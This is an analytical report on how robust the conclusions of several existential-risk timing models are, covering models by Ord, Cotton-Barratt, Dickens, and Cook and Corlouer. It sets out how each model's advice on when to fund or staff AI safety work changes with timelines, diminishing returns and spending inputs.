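# Sensitivity and robustness of conclusions about when to do existential-risk research

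## What timing models calculate and how their inputs enter

An existential risk is a danger that could end human life or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are standard examples, and many people who study such risks rank advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the most serious. Anyone who wants to reduce an existential risk has to choose when to act as well as how. A foundation can fund safety research this year, recruit and train people to do the research later, or invest its money and wait until the danger is close and easier to understand. A timing model is a formal model that compares the value of the same effort or money at different dates before a risk arrives.

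Most of the inputs to a timing model are guesses. Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, how fast the number of safety researchers will grow, or how much of today's research will still matter by then. Advice such as "recruit first" or "spend faster" is therefore only worth following if it still follows from the model when the guesses change. Some of this advice is much less sensitive to such changes than the rest.

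### Why the date of the work matters

The timing question arises for any risk that is more likely at some times than at others. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts asteroid impacts, which are about as likely in one decade as in another, with climate change, whose largest effects are probably far off. For AI, the date is the central unknown. The deadline, T, is the number of years from now until AI able to cause an existential catastrophe arrives and safety work must be ready. A timeline distribution is a probability distribution over that date. The time before the deadline must be divided between direct work, which is research or policy work that itself lowers the risk, and field-building, which increases the number or skill of the people who will do direct work later.

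In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord (2014) argued that distant problems are hard to foresee, so direct work done decades early may go to the wrong problem, while field-building keeps more of its value and has longer to produce results. His colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out a reason to do direct work early anyway. If the deadline for reducing a risk comes soon, only the few people working now can do anything about it. Ord later added a note to his essay saying that this effect could be large.

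Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to high-school students looks much less valuable if the date is 2027, because most of them would still be students. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques look most valuable if the date is 2027.

### What goes in and what comes out

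Four published models recur throughout the literature on this question. Ord's essay is qualitative, with a few guessed magnitudes. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, wrote down two short formulas and asked colleagues for the numbers. Dickens (2021), in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, built a small computer model of a donor who decides once a decade how much to spend. The most elaborate of the four comes from Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, who model a funder's yearly spending with about 40 adjustable inputs. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.)

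| Model | What it decides | What it maximises | Headline advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Which types of work to do in which decade | Value of labour in reducing existential risk (no formula) | Field-building and strategy first, research on specific risks later |
| Cotton-Barratt | Whether extra work should target AI within 20 years or AI 20 to 70 years away | Chance of averting an existential catastrophe | Early scenarios may be getting too little work, though they are less likely |
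| Dickens | Share of capital to spend on safety research each decade | Expected logarithm of the capital left after a safe AGI, with zero for extinction | Shorter timelines call for faster spending, with a peak near 3% a year for a 2050 median |
| Cook and Corlouer | Yearly spending on research and on influence over AI developers | Probability that AGI goes well | Spend at least 5% of capital a year, in some cases up to 35% |

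Cook and Corlouer's model gives each spending schedule a score. For every year in which AGI might arrive, the model calculates how much research and influence the schedule would have built up by then and converts that stock into a chance of success. It multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives in that year and applies a small discount for other catastrophes. The schedule's score is the sum of these results over all years, and a computer searches for the schedule with the highest score.

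Cotton-Barratt's approach is simpler. He takes the existing path of effort as given and asks what one more unit of work would add, which reduces the problem to a few ratios that a reader can multiply by hand. The answer holds only for additions that are small relative to the whole field, because a large foundation that followed it would change the totals used in the calculation.

The choice of what to maximise, shown in the third column of the table, is also an input. In an early draft, Dickens minimised the probability of extinction. The best schedule then spent a much larger share of the budget each decade than in the published version, where money left over after a safe AGI has value of its own. In both versions, shorter timelines meant faster spending, but the rates differed a good deal.

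Ord and Cotton-Barratt reason about labour and the other two about money, but the two approaches are more similar than they seem. Nobody can store a year of work, but a year spent recruiting yields more years of work later, much as an investment yields more money. When a reader proposed treating direct research as spending and field-building as saving, Dickens accepted the comparison. None of the four addresses when anyone should build the dangerous technology itself, which is a separate problem with its own models, such as the one Bostrom (2026) uses to examine the best time to develop superintelligence.

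### Diminishing returns and the logarithm

Timing models include two kinds of diminishing returns, where each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before. The first applies within a single year. A funder who doubles spending in one year will get less than double the research, because good people and projects run short. Cook and Corlouer assume by default that doubling spending produces only about 23% more research. This effect favours spreading spending over time. The second applies to the total effort accumulated before the deadline. The ten-thousandth person-year on a problem is less likely than the tenth to make the difference.

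How much less likely? In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt derived an answer from ignorance alone. Suppose a problem has some threshold D. Once D units of resources have gone in, we have the solution, and before that we have nothing. We do not know D, and our ignorance extends to its order of magnitude: no tenfold range, say from 100 to 1,000, has more than about a 30% chance of containing it. A rough but workable description of such a belief gives every order of magnitude between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y the same probability. The chance that z units are enough is then

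ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

So the probability of success rises with the logarithm of total work, and each doubling of work adds the same amount. If the problem might take anything from ten person-years to a million, each doubling adds about 6 percentage points, whether from 100 to 200 person-years or from 100,000 to 200,000.

The value of one extra unit is the slope of that curve, 1/(z·ln(y/x)). The term ln(y/x), which measures the range of our uncertainty, is the same for every use of effort on a given problem, so it cancels when we compare two uses. That leaves 1/z, where z is the total work. This factor is fairly robust. Cotton-Barratt gets it again, with a different multiplier, if we update on having already spent z without success, and also gets it with a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed distribution that suits even greater uncertainty.

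This affects timing because an early deadline leaves less time for work to accumulate. Suppose the field completes 5,000 person-years if AI comes soon and 50,000 if it comes late. An extra person-year that is equally relevant in both cases is then worth ten times as much in the early case, which offsets that case being ten times less likely.

Cotton-Barratt gives a second argument, for a whole research field instead of a single puzzle. It assumes many separate problems whose difficulties span several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to the benefits of solving them. If researchers take the easiest problems first, each tenfold band of difficulty contains about as many problems, and so offers about as much benefit, as the last, but takes ten times as much work to clear. This again gives logarithmic returns, which here describe both the field's actual record and our expectations beforehand.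 The returns are only roughly logarithmic. In one of his spreadsheet examples, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the one before and researchers working on all of them in parallel, doubling the total work from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of about 1.4, instead of the 2 that logarithmic returns would give. With 200 problems the factor was 1.9.

The approximation is worst at the start of a field and close to its end, where there is no broad spread of difficulties to average over. It also fails if we know that part of a problem requires a fixed amount of routine labour, or that a slow but certain method exists, because our beliefs then cluster around a known figure. In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt warned that his conclusions relied quite a bit on the logarithmic assumption and that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially affect them.

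The later models use other curves. Dickens assumes a bell curve over the logarithm of the required spending, which tapers off at both ends instead of ending abruptly. Cook and Corlouer make the chance of success an S-shaped function of accumulated research and influence. Near the bottom of the S, extra work becomes more valuable as the total grows, which cannot happen with a logarithmic curve. The S shape also makes their model's schedule depend on how hard the user thinks the problem is, whereas difficulty cancels out of a purely logarithmic comparison on one problem.

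### A running example

A small model makes it easier to see how each input affects whether a person should spend the coming year on direct work or on field-building. The model is this report's own illustration and takes its parts from Ord and Cotton-Barratt, neither of whom published it in this form.

The inputs are a growth rate, g, at which the safety workforce expands each year; a nearsightedness rate, δ, at which work loses relevance for each year it comes ahead of the deadline; and a distribution for the deadline T. Returns are logarithmic. If W people work on safety today, W·exp(gt) will do so t years from now, and the same formula run backwards describes the past. A year of work at time t comes T − t years early, so a share exp(−δ(T − t)) of it is still relevant at the deadline. Multiply the two and add up (that is, integrate) over all time until T. The total relevant work at the deadline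 comes to

R = W·exp(gT)/a, where a = g + δ.

Now add one person-year of direct work today. By the deadline exp(−δT) of it is still relevant, and since an extra unit is worth one divided by the total, its value is

exp(−δT)/R = (a/W)·exp(−aT).

Suppose instead that the person spends the year on field-building and so adds m lasting workers. The example assumes that a recruit's effect grows with the field: recruits bring in others at the rate g, so the added group numbers m·exp(gt) after t years. Their relevant work between today and the deadline adds up to m·exp(−δT)·(exp(aT) − 1)/a. Divide by R again, and the value is

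(m/W)·(1 − exp(−aT)).

The deadline is uncertain, so we take the average of both values over the timeline distribution. T appears only in the term exp(−aT), whose average we can call M = E[exp(−aT)]. Direct work is then worth aM/W and field-building m(1 − M)/W. They are equal when m takes the value

m* = aM/(1 − M).

The break-even recruitment rate, m*, is the number of lasting extra workers that one person-year of field-building must add to match one person-year of direct work. A high m* favors direct work because field-building must add more workers to match it.

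If g = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and the deadline is certain to fall in 10 years, then a = 0.3, M = exp(−3), or about 0.05, and m* is about 0.016. A field-builder therefore breaks even by gaining the field one lasting recruit per 64 person-years. A direct count gives the same result. The year of direct work leaves 0.37 of a relevant person-year at the deadline, while one recruit, together with everyone who later joins because of them, leaves about 23.4, which is 64 times as much. With no growth and no nearsightedness, the same recruit would work for ten years, and the break-even rate would be one recruit per ten person-years.

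The values of g and δ are round numbers within the range of published guesses. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, a movement to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year. A g of 0.2 corresponds to 22% a year. The nearest published figure for δ is the yearly depreciation of research in Cook and Corlouer's model, which is 3% by default, with a 90% interval from 1 to 20%.

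The certain deadline is the model's least realistic assumption. In *Broad timelines*, Ord (2026) gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. The model accounts for this uncertainty through M, the average of exp(−aT) over possible deadlines, which lies between 0 and 1. Because exp(−aT) falls steeply as T increases, early dates contribute most of M. Replacing a certain deadline in 10 years with equal chances of 5 and 15 years keeps the average deadline the same but more than doubles M, and the break-even rate rises from one recruit per 64 person-years to one per 25.

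### Sensitive, uncertain and decisive inputs

An input is sensitive if changing it moves the output a lot, and uncertain if we do not know its value well. Decision-makers usually want to know whether an input can reverse the advice, which neither property settles.

To get advice from the running example, we also need to guess what field-builders actually achieve. If they gain one lasting recruit per 20 person-years (m = 0.05), field-building wins by a factor of about three with the ten-year deadline. We now change one input at a time.

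The size of today's workforce, W, is uncertain because people disagree about who counts as a safety researcher, but it drops out of the formula. The nearsightedness rate, δ, is also uncertain, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts m* by half. Yet no non-negative δ reverses the advice, because even at δ = 0 the break-even rate is only one recruit per 32 person-years, or about 0.031. A short deadline does reverse it. If the deadline is five years away, m* is 0.086, well above 0.05, and direct work is better. The two options are equally good when the deadline is about six and a half years away.

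British government economists call such a tipping point a switching value. Designing Buildings Wiki's *Switching value* quotes the 2018 edition of the Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, which defined it as the value an input would need for the recommendation to switch to another option or to no funding. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* has separate chapters on sensitivity analysis and switching values. A switching value is alarming only if it lies within the range we find plausible. For the AI deadline, six and a half years is plainly within that range on Ord's distribution or almost anyone's.

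One-at-a-time analysis changes a single input while the others stay fixed. The STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes* notes that this misses interactions between inputs and ignores how likely their different values are. Both problems arise here. The switching value of six and a half years holds only for g = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and m = 0.05.

### What the example leaves out

The example depends on structural assumptions as well as numbers, and changing one of those assumptions can reverse the advice. If recruits stay in the field but bring in nobody else, because outside events drive its growth, the break-even rate with the ten-year deadline rises from one recruit per 64 person-years to one per 17. A field-builder who recruits one person per 20 person-years then falls just short. The example also assumes that direct work attracts no one. Ord thought that early research might earn the subject academic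 credibility and so draw people in, which would make the two options less distinct.

Growth in the example never levels off, but Ord expected a movement to grow exponentially only until the most easily reached people had joined. At g = 0.2, the workforce grows 7-fold in ten years, which a small field might manage, but 400-fold in thirty years.

The model also leaves out the possibility of a fast takeoff, meaning a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI that is too quick for much safety research in between. This matters because, with a = 0.3, half of the relevant work in the example takes place in the last 2.3 years before the deadline, when the workforce is largest and understands the problem best. A takeoff that cut those years short would remove much of the work that today's recruits are meant to do. However, AI systems that could help with safety research would make those years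 more productive than the formula assumes.

Finally, the example contains a single community that grows at a steady rate, but AI companies and governments may spend far more on safety as the danger becomes obvious. If the deadline is known, a fixed amount of outside work would reduce the value of both options by the same proportion and leave m* unchanged. But if it is uncertain, the outside money would arrive mostly in scenarios where AI comes late, so extra work there would count for less. Early deadlines would then weigh more heavily in the average, which raises m* and favours direct work now.

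## Early versus late AI scenarios: one model, many expert estimates

Early AI scenarios deserve more weight than their probability alone would suggest, and in a 2015 report Cotton-Barratt tried to estimate how much more. He compared an early scenario, in which roughly human-level general AI first arrives within 20 years (by 2035), with a late one, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years off (2035 to 2085). He left out worlds in which AI takes even longer, since today's work probably matters less in them. He wanted to know which scenario an extra unit of safety work should target.

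### Work that adds and work that attracts

Cotton-Barratt built two models. The direct-value model assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much work other people do. Writing S for the early ("soon") problem and L for the late one, the value of a unit aimed at S relative to a unit aimed at L is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

p is the probability of facing each problem. The relevance, n, measures how useful a unit of work done now is compared with one done just before AI arrives, so it captures nearsightedness. r is the total relevant work that each problem will have received by its deadline. We divide by r because, with logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is worth 1/r.

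Since nobody knows r, we need an average, and Cotton-Barratt points out that we should average 1/r rather than r. This can make a large difference. Suppose the early problem is equally likely to get 1,000 or 9,000 person-years. The average total is 5,000, but the average of 1/r is 1/1,800, so an extra person-year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be 1,800.

The growth model goes to the other extreme and assumes that work attracts more work. If the field has done 100 person-years on a problem, one more raises the total by 1%. The total then grows exponentially and stays 1% higher than it would have been, whatever the date. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success in ten years as in fifty. The deadline and the amount of future work therefore both drop out, and only the work done so far, h, remains:

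v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

Field-building in the running example behaves in much the same way. Its value approaches m/W as the deadline recedes and then hardly changes.

### The guesses and what they imply

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to estimate the ratios. He collected eight estimates of the probability ratio after a discussion, and five estimates of each other ratio without discussion. With the median estimates, the two models lead to opposite conclusions. The direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so early-targeted work is about three times as valuable as late-targeted work. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so late-targeted work is about 1.5 times as valuable as early-targeted work.

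Cotton-Barratt calculated the result using only the median estimates, but his list of estimates is enough for a one-at-a-time analysis. The last two columns below, calculated for this report from his figures, show the result at each input's lowest and highest estimate, with the other inputs at their medians. A result above 1 favours early-targeted work.

| Input | Estimates | Direct-value model (3.3 at medians) | Growth model (0.66 at medians) |
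|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 0.17 to 1.7, median 0.22 | 2.6 to 25.5 | 0.51 to 5.1 |
| Relevance, early ÷ late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 | not used |
| Total resources, late ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 | not used |
| Past work, late ÷ early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | not used | 0.22 to 2.2 |

Only the lowest estimate of total resources reverses the direct-value model's conclusion by itself. It implies that the late problem will receive 1.4 times as much relevant work as the early one, despite having decades longer. The conclusion switches at a ratio of 3, and the other four estimates are all above that. The low estimate could still be right if most safety work happens in a rush shortly before AI arrives, since the two totals could then be similar whatever the date.

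The growth model's conclusion is easier to reverse. Either of the two highest estimates of past work reverses it, as does the highest probability ratio. Four of the eight estimates of that ratio lie between 0.17 and 0.22, and the other four are higher, reaching 1.7. At least one researcher in 2015 therefore thought early AI was more likely than late AI, although Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone agreed that late AI was more likely.

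Changing several inputs together widens the range greatly. The direct-value model gives 0.12 when every input is at its least favourable estimate for early work and 153 when every input is at its most favourable, a nearly 1,300-fold difference. Total resources contribute a factor of 21 to this spread, probability 10 and relevance 6. The growth model's range is 0.17 to 17.

These extremes exaggerate the disagreement, since one person is unlikely to have given all the lowest or all the highest figures. A fairer test keeps the median probability ratio and combines each relevance estimate with each resources estimate. Of the 25 combinations, 19 favour early-targeted work, and five of the six exceptions use the 1.4 figure for resources. The direct-value result is therefore less fragile than its range suggests, though it depends entirely on five people's guesses about quantities that almost nobody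 had studied.

The report lists the estimates for each input separately, so readers cannot reconstruct any one person's set. Cotton-Barratt, who collected the estimates, concluded that swapping one person's for another's might turn a definite preference for early-targeted work into a definite preference for late-targeted work. He thought better estimates might be easy to get because the inputs had received so little attention. Kumar reported in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt* (2016) that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, recommended a grant of $119,670 for a project to improve the estimates. The plan was to estimate nearsightedness from old predictions about how to deal with coming challenges, and to combine the inputs into one joint probability distribution. Kumar's account mentions a workshop and informal models of the inputs but gives no revised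 values.

### Between the two models

Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. If the direct and growth effects of work add together, then with the median inputs, early-targeted work is better unless the growth effect of late-targeted work is worth more than about 7 times its direct effect. A young field with most of its work still ahead would easily exceed that ratio if earlier work caused all of its growth, but might not if outside events caused nearly all of it.

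This fits his conclusion that work on the late problem is useful mainly because it attracts attention and further work, and that people doing it should optimise for that. A technical paper aimed at AI in 2070 has little value on either model if nobody reads it.

Because explicit models can be brittle, Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would neglect early scenarios if nobody corrected them. People like problems to be close and concrete, which favours early scenarios. But they also hate looking silly, and someone who devotes twenty years to a scenario with a 1% chance will, 99 times out of 100, seem to have wasted that time. He thought this second tendency was probably stronger, and took it as weak support for more work on early scenarios.

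### Are the two targets really separate?

The simplified formulas omit a few factors that Cotton-Barratt expected to be close to 1. One of them accounts for being more uncertain about the difficulty of one problem than the other. If the plausible difficulty spans six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, it changes the ratio by a factor of 2. That could push a ratio of 0.66 above 1 and reverse the conclusion, but a ratio of 3.3 would stay above 1.

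Both models also treat averting a catastrophe as equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Forethought disputes this. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, and 55 to 90% more than if it happens by 2045. These estimates are also rough, but the differences are all below a factor of two, so again they matter only when the models' results are close to 1.

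The assumption that work on one problem does nothing for the other is more serious. Cotton-Barratt called it unrealistic and was unsure which way it shifted the answer. When a reader asked what early-targeted work would look like, he suggested studying the architectures most likely to produce AI, designing ways to contain it, and collecting high-quality data on human values in case AI systems could learn values easily. He admitted that all of these might be useless. The reader replied that early-targeted research could also create an environment for more and better research for late scenarios.

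Others have since made similar arguments. Forethought notes that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. A commenter on Ord's *Broad timelines* expects work focused on short timelines to transfer well to longer ones, and thinks work focused on long timelines tends to transfer less well to shorter ones in practice.

Suppose a unit of early-targeted work also delivers a share s of what a late-targeted unit would achieve if AI comes late, with no transfer the other way. We then add s to both results. Once s exceeds 0.34, the growth model also favours early-targeted work, so the two models agree. Transfer from late-targeted to early-targeted work would raise the required share. None of these sources has measured transfer in either direction.

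### The same model with forecasts from 2026

The probability ratio is the input with the most new evidence. With the other inputs at their 2015 medians, the direct-value model favours early-targeted work if more than about 6% of the probability of AI before 2085 falls before 2035. The growth model favours it only if that share is more than 25%. The models therefore give different results only when the share is between those figures, and the 2015 median estimate, which corresponds to 18%, is in that range.

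In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median expert gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Drawing straight lines between these points gives about 17% by 2035 and 89% by 2085.

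One short-timeline forecast comes from Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project. In the group's forecast update for the second quarter of 2026, he gives an 80% chance that an "Automated Coder" will exist by January 2035. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If the other 20% all falls before 2085, the probability ratio is 4. If some of it falls later, the ratio is higher.

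| Source of the probability ratio | Share of probability before 2035 | Ratio | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate, 2015 | 18% | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | 19% | 0.24 | 3.6 | 0.72 |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project, 2026 | 80% | 4 | 60 | 12 |

Using the long forecast changes almost nothing, and the two models still give conflicting results. With the short forecast, early-targeted work comes out far ahead in both models.

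The two forecasts concern different events, and neither matches the "roughly human-level" AI of the 2015 report. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a higher standard, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An Automated Coder is a lower standard, and Halstead's forecast also assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. But the conclusion from the short forecast would hold at a probability well below 80%. If human-level AI is as likely before 2035 as between 2035 and 2085, the growth model gives 3. Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had a median answer of June 2033 in October 2025, which implies that the earlier period is at least as likely as the later one.

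The result also depends on where the boundary between early and late falls. By 2026 the window up to 2035 had shrunk to nine years, but the Oxford researchers had guessed their other ratios for a twenty-year window. Cotton-Barratt called the cut-off somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to change it. If we move both windows forward, so that early means before 2046 and late means 2046 to 2096, the long forecast gives a probability ratio of about 0.7. The direct-value model then gives about 11 and the growth model about 2.2. Both results clearly favour early-targeted work, even on the long forecast, provided that the old guesses about resources, relevance and past work still hold.

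There is little new evidence on those guesses. An essay on the blog Multiplier uses a comparable adjustment for how neglected and how tractable the problem is at different dates. It multiplies the value of work by 3 for worlds before 2029 and by 1/3 for worlds after 2036, relative to the years between. The earliest and latest worlds therefore differ by a factor of 9, compared with 15 for the median relevance and resources estimates of 2015. The essay takes its probabilities from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who places 15% of the important decisions about AI before 2029 and 40% after 2036. Multiplying the ratio of these probabilities by 9 gives 3.4 in favour of the early period, almost exactly the 3.3 of the direct-value model. The match is probably a coincidence, since the windows are different and the multipliers are uncertain. The essay's author adapted them from answers to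 another question in a 2024 internal survey and warns that they may be totally wrong.

The essay applies these numbers to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective afterwards. The degree is worth taking under Greenblatt's distribution alone, but starting work immediately is better when the multipliers are included.

The most modest claim in the 2015 report holds up best, that neither target beats the other by several orders of magnitude. With the median inputs, the values of the two targets differ by no more than a factor of about three. Cotton-Barratt inferred that an unusually good opportunity aimed at one window will often be better than a typical opportunity aimed at the other, so the quality of a particular project can matter more than its target date. But with the short forecast, the direct-value model favors early work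 by a factor of 60, and a late-targeted project would have to be extraordinary to compete.

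## A spending model with forty inputs, varied one at a time

Cotton-Barratt's formulas suit only small additions to a field's work. Cook and Corlouer modelled a funder big enough to determine the total amount of work. It controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year it decides how much to spend on research, how much on influence over AI developers, and how much to keep invested.

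Research here means whatever would help AGI go well if the funder had complete control of the system, including technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is the funder's degree of control over AGI development, through personal connections or policy. The model tracks only stocks of money, research and influence, as Cook later noted, and does not count labour separately. Training a researcher adds to the research stock, just as finishing a paper does. The model can therefore be used to compare acting now with saving, but not to compare direct work with field-building, which is the choice in the running example.

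### Three stocks and a score

Money, M, grows at a rate r and falls with spending. If the funder spends x a year on research and y a year on influence, then

dM/dt = rM − x − y.

(Several of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.) Research, R, and influence, I, grow with spending and decay with time:

dR/dt = x^η · R^α + λR

dI/dt = y^η · I^α · c(t) + λI.

Each equation has its own values of η, α and λ. η sets how quickly returns diminish within a year. A larger stock makes the next unit cheaper if α is above zero and more expensive if α is below zero. λ is negative when a stock decays. The factor c(t) shrinks over time, so a dollar buys less influence as more groups compete for AI developers' attention and more developers appear.

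The two stocks combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here γ is the weight on research and ρ sets how well one stock can substitute for the other. Suppose the weights are equal and the funder has 100 units of research but only 10 of influence. If the two are perfect substitutes (ρ = 1), preparedness is their average, 55. At the default ρ of 0.3, it is about 38. At ρ = −10, it is just under 11, because the scarcer stock then largely determines preparedness.

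If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1/(1 + exp(−l(S − S₀))).

This is the S-shaped curve. S₀ is the preparedness at which success is an even bet, and l is the steepness. Users do not have to guess S₀ directly. They enter the chance of success if AGI arrived this year, and that fixes it. The score of a schedule is then

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · exp(−d·t) dt,

where p(t) is the timeline distribution and d is the discount rate, which covers other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

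People disagree about how likely AGI is to go badly, or to go well, whatever anyone does, but this disagreement doesn't affect which spending schedule is best. Including worlds where effort makes no difference shifts and rescales every schedule's score in the same way. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% can therefore agree on how fast to spend, provided they agree about the worlds where effort does make a difference.

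### Finding the best schedule

No formula gives the best schedule, so Cook and Corlouer use optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing a path over time. The method attaches a shadow price to each stock, which is the amount that one extra unit at a given date would add to the final score. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and the last dollar saved all add the same amount. If v is the shadow price of research and w that of money, research spending must satisfy

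η · x^(η−1) · R^α · v = w.

The price of money falls over time at the rate r, because a dollar held earlier has longer to grow. The price of research is a sum over all later dates at which AGI might arrive. Each term multiplies the discounted probability of arrival on that date by the share of today's research that will have survived and by how much an extra unit of research would then raise the chance of success. With the default η of 0.3 and α of 0, doubling v relative to w raises research spending about 2.7-fold.

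The remaining conditions are that the stocks start at today's estimates and the money runs out by the end of the horizon in 2100. A routine from SciPy, a scientific library for Python, searches for a path that meets all the conditions, and further optimisation may then improve it. Cook and Corlouer warn that their method does not always find the best schedule. The result may be a local optimum, better than similar schedules but worse than some quite different one.

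### Where the numbers come from

The default values are Cook's guesses, which Corlouer does not necessarily endorse. Cook writes that he spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The main defaults, with his 90% ranges, are as follows.

| Input | Default | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5 to 5% |
| Starting capital | $4 billion | $1 to 15 billion |
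| Growth of capital at first | 20% a year | 5 to 40% |
| Growth of capital eventually | 8.5% a year | 3 to 15% |
| Returns to spending (η), research | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Returns to spending (η), influence | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Effect of stock on price (α), research | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of stock on price (α), influence | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Decay of research | 3% a year | 1 to 20% |
| Decay of influence | 25% a year | 15 to 300% |
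| Lowest influence per dollar, compared with 2015 | 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.1 |

Some of these ranges are very wide. Influence that decays at 15% a year has a half-life of almost five years, while at 300% only a twentieth remains after one year.

The starting capital shows how quickly such a guess can go out of date. Cook counted about $32 billion among donors in the effective altruism community and assumed that roughly 15% was for AI risk, which gave him at least $4 billion. More than half of the $32 billion was the estimated fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after the post appeared. Without his money, the same reasoning gives about $2.3 billion. That is still well inside the 90% range, which is a point in favor of giving ranges.

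### Nine combinations of difficulty and timeline

The main results come from nine runs that combine three timelines, with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, with three levels of difficulty. In the easy case, AGI arriving this year would have a 25% chance of going well, and the S-curve is steep (l = 0.20). The chance and l are 10% and 0.10 in the medium case, and 4% and 0.05 in the hard case. Each cell below gives the average share of capital spent per year from 2022 to 2030 under the best schedule. The figure in brackets is the improvement in the score over spending a constant 4% a year, split equally between research and influence.

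| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (+37.6%) | 18% (+18.4%) | 15% (+11.8%) |
| Medium | 30% (+39.3%) | 12% (+14.9%) | 10% (+12.0%) |
| Hard | 35% (+12.3%) | 8% (+5.85%) | 5% (+1.55%) |

The spending rates are approximate, and the post gives inconsistent rates for hard problems. For the 2040 median, Cook and Corlouer give 8% in one place and 6% in another. For the 2050 median, they give 5%, 6.5% and 9%. If 6% and 9% were the right pair, spending on a hard problem would rise between the 2040 and 2050 medians, against the trend everywhere else. In their discussion, they also put the gain for a medium problem with a 2040 median at around 30%, twice the figure in the grid.

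Every cell exceeds the 1 to 3% a year that Cook and Corlouer estimate the community was spending. In most cells, research and influence each receive about half of the money. Spending on influence falls faster after 2030, probably because competition makes influence more expensive.

The gains are relative improvements in the score, and they are smaller than one might expect from the gaps in spending. In the first year of the hard case with a 2030 median, a constant 4% rate puts $80 million into research, while a 35% rate split equally puts in $700 million. With η at 0.3, nearly nine times the money produces only 1.9 times as much research. For a hard problem with a 2050 median, the gain is so small that the choice between a constant 4% and the optimised schedule hardly matters. Cook and Corlouer call all these gains lower bounds, because better schedules may exist and because they score the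 constant schedule over a longer period than the optimised one.

In the hard case with a 2030 median, spending a constant 4% a year beats spending exactly what the capital earns, which would start at about 20% a year. This is another oddity, because the best schedule is faster than both. It is 12.3% better than the constant 4% and 15% better than spending the earnings. This could be one more inconsistency in the post. It could also be real, because on a hard problem a funder may do better by either spending very fast or letting the money grow for a late AGI than by spending at a rate in between.

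### Why difficulty works in both directions

A harder problem raises the recommended spending rate from 25% to 35% if the median is 2030, but lowers it from 15% to 5% if the median is 2050. The direction differs because of the funder's position on the S-curve, which we can work out from the inputs.

| Difficulty | Extra preparedness needed for an even chance | Value of one more unit today | Value of one more unit at the middle of the curve |
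|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.5 units | 3.75 percentage points | 5 points |
| Medium | 22 units | 0.9 points | 2.5 points |
| Hard | 64 units | 0.19 points | 1.25 points |

The funder is already close to the steepest part of the curve when the problem is easy, but far to the left of it when the problem is hard. The curve is flat there, so a unit of preparedness adds very little, though it makes the next unit more valuable.

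If the problem is hard and the median AGI date is 2050, saving makes sense. A lognormal curve fitted to Cook and Corlouer's figures gives only about a 9% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, and the funder would probably fail in that case anyway. Meanwhile, the capital grows quickly, so the funder can buy a much larger stock by the time AGI is likely. If the median is 2030, a curve fitted the same way gives only about a 12% chance that AGI arrives after 2040, so money saved for the 2040s would probably come too late. The funder can then reach the steeper part of the success curve in time only by spending heavily at once.

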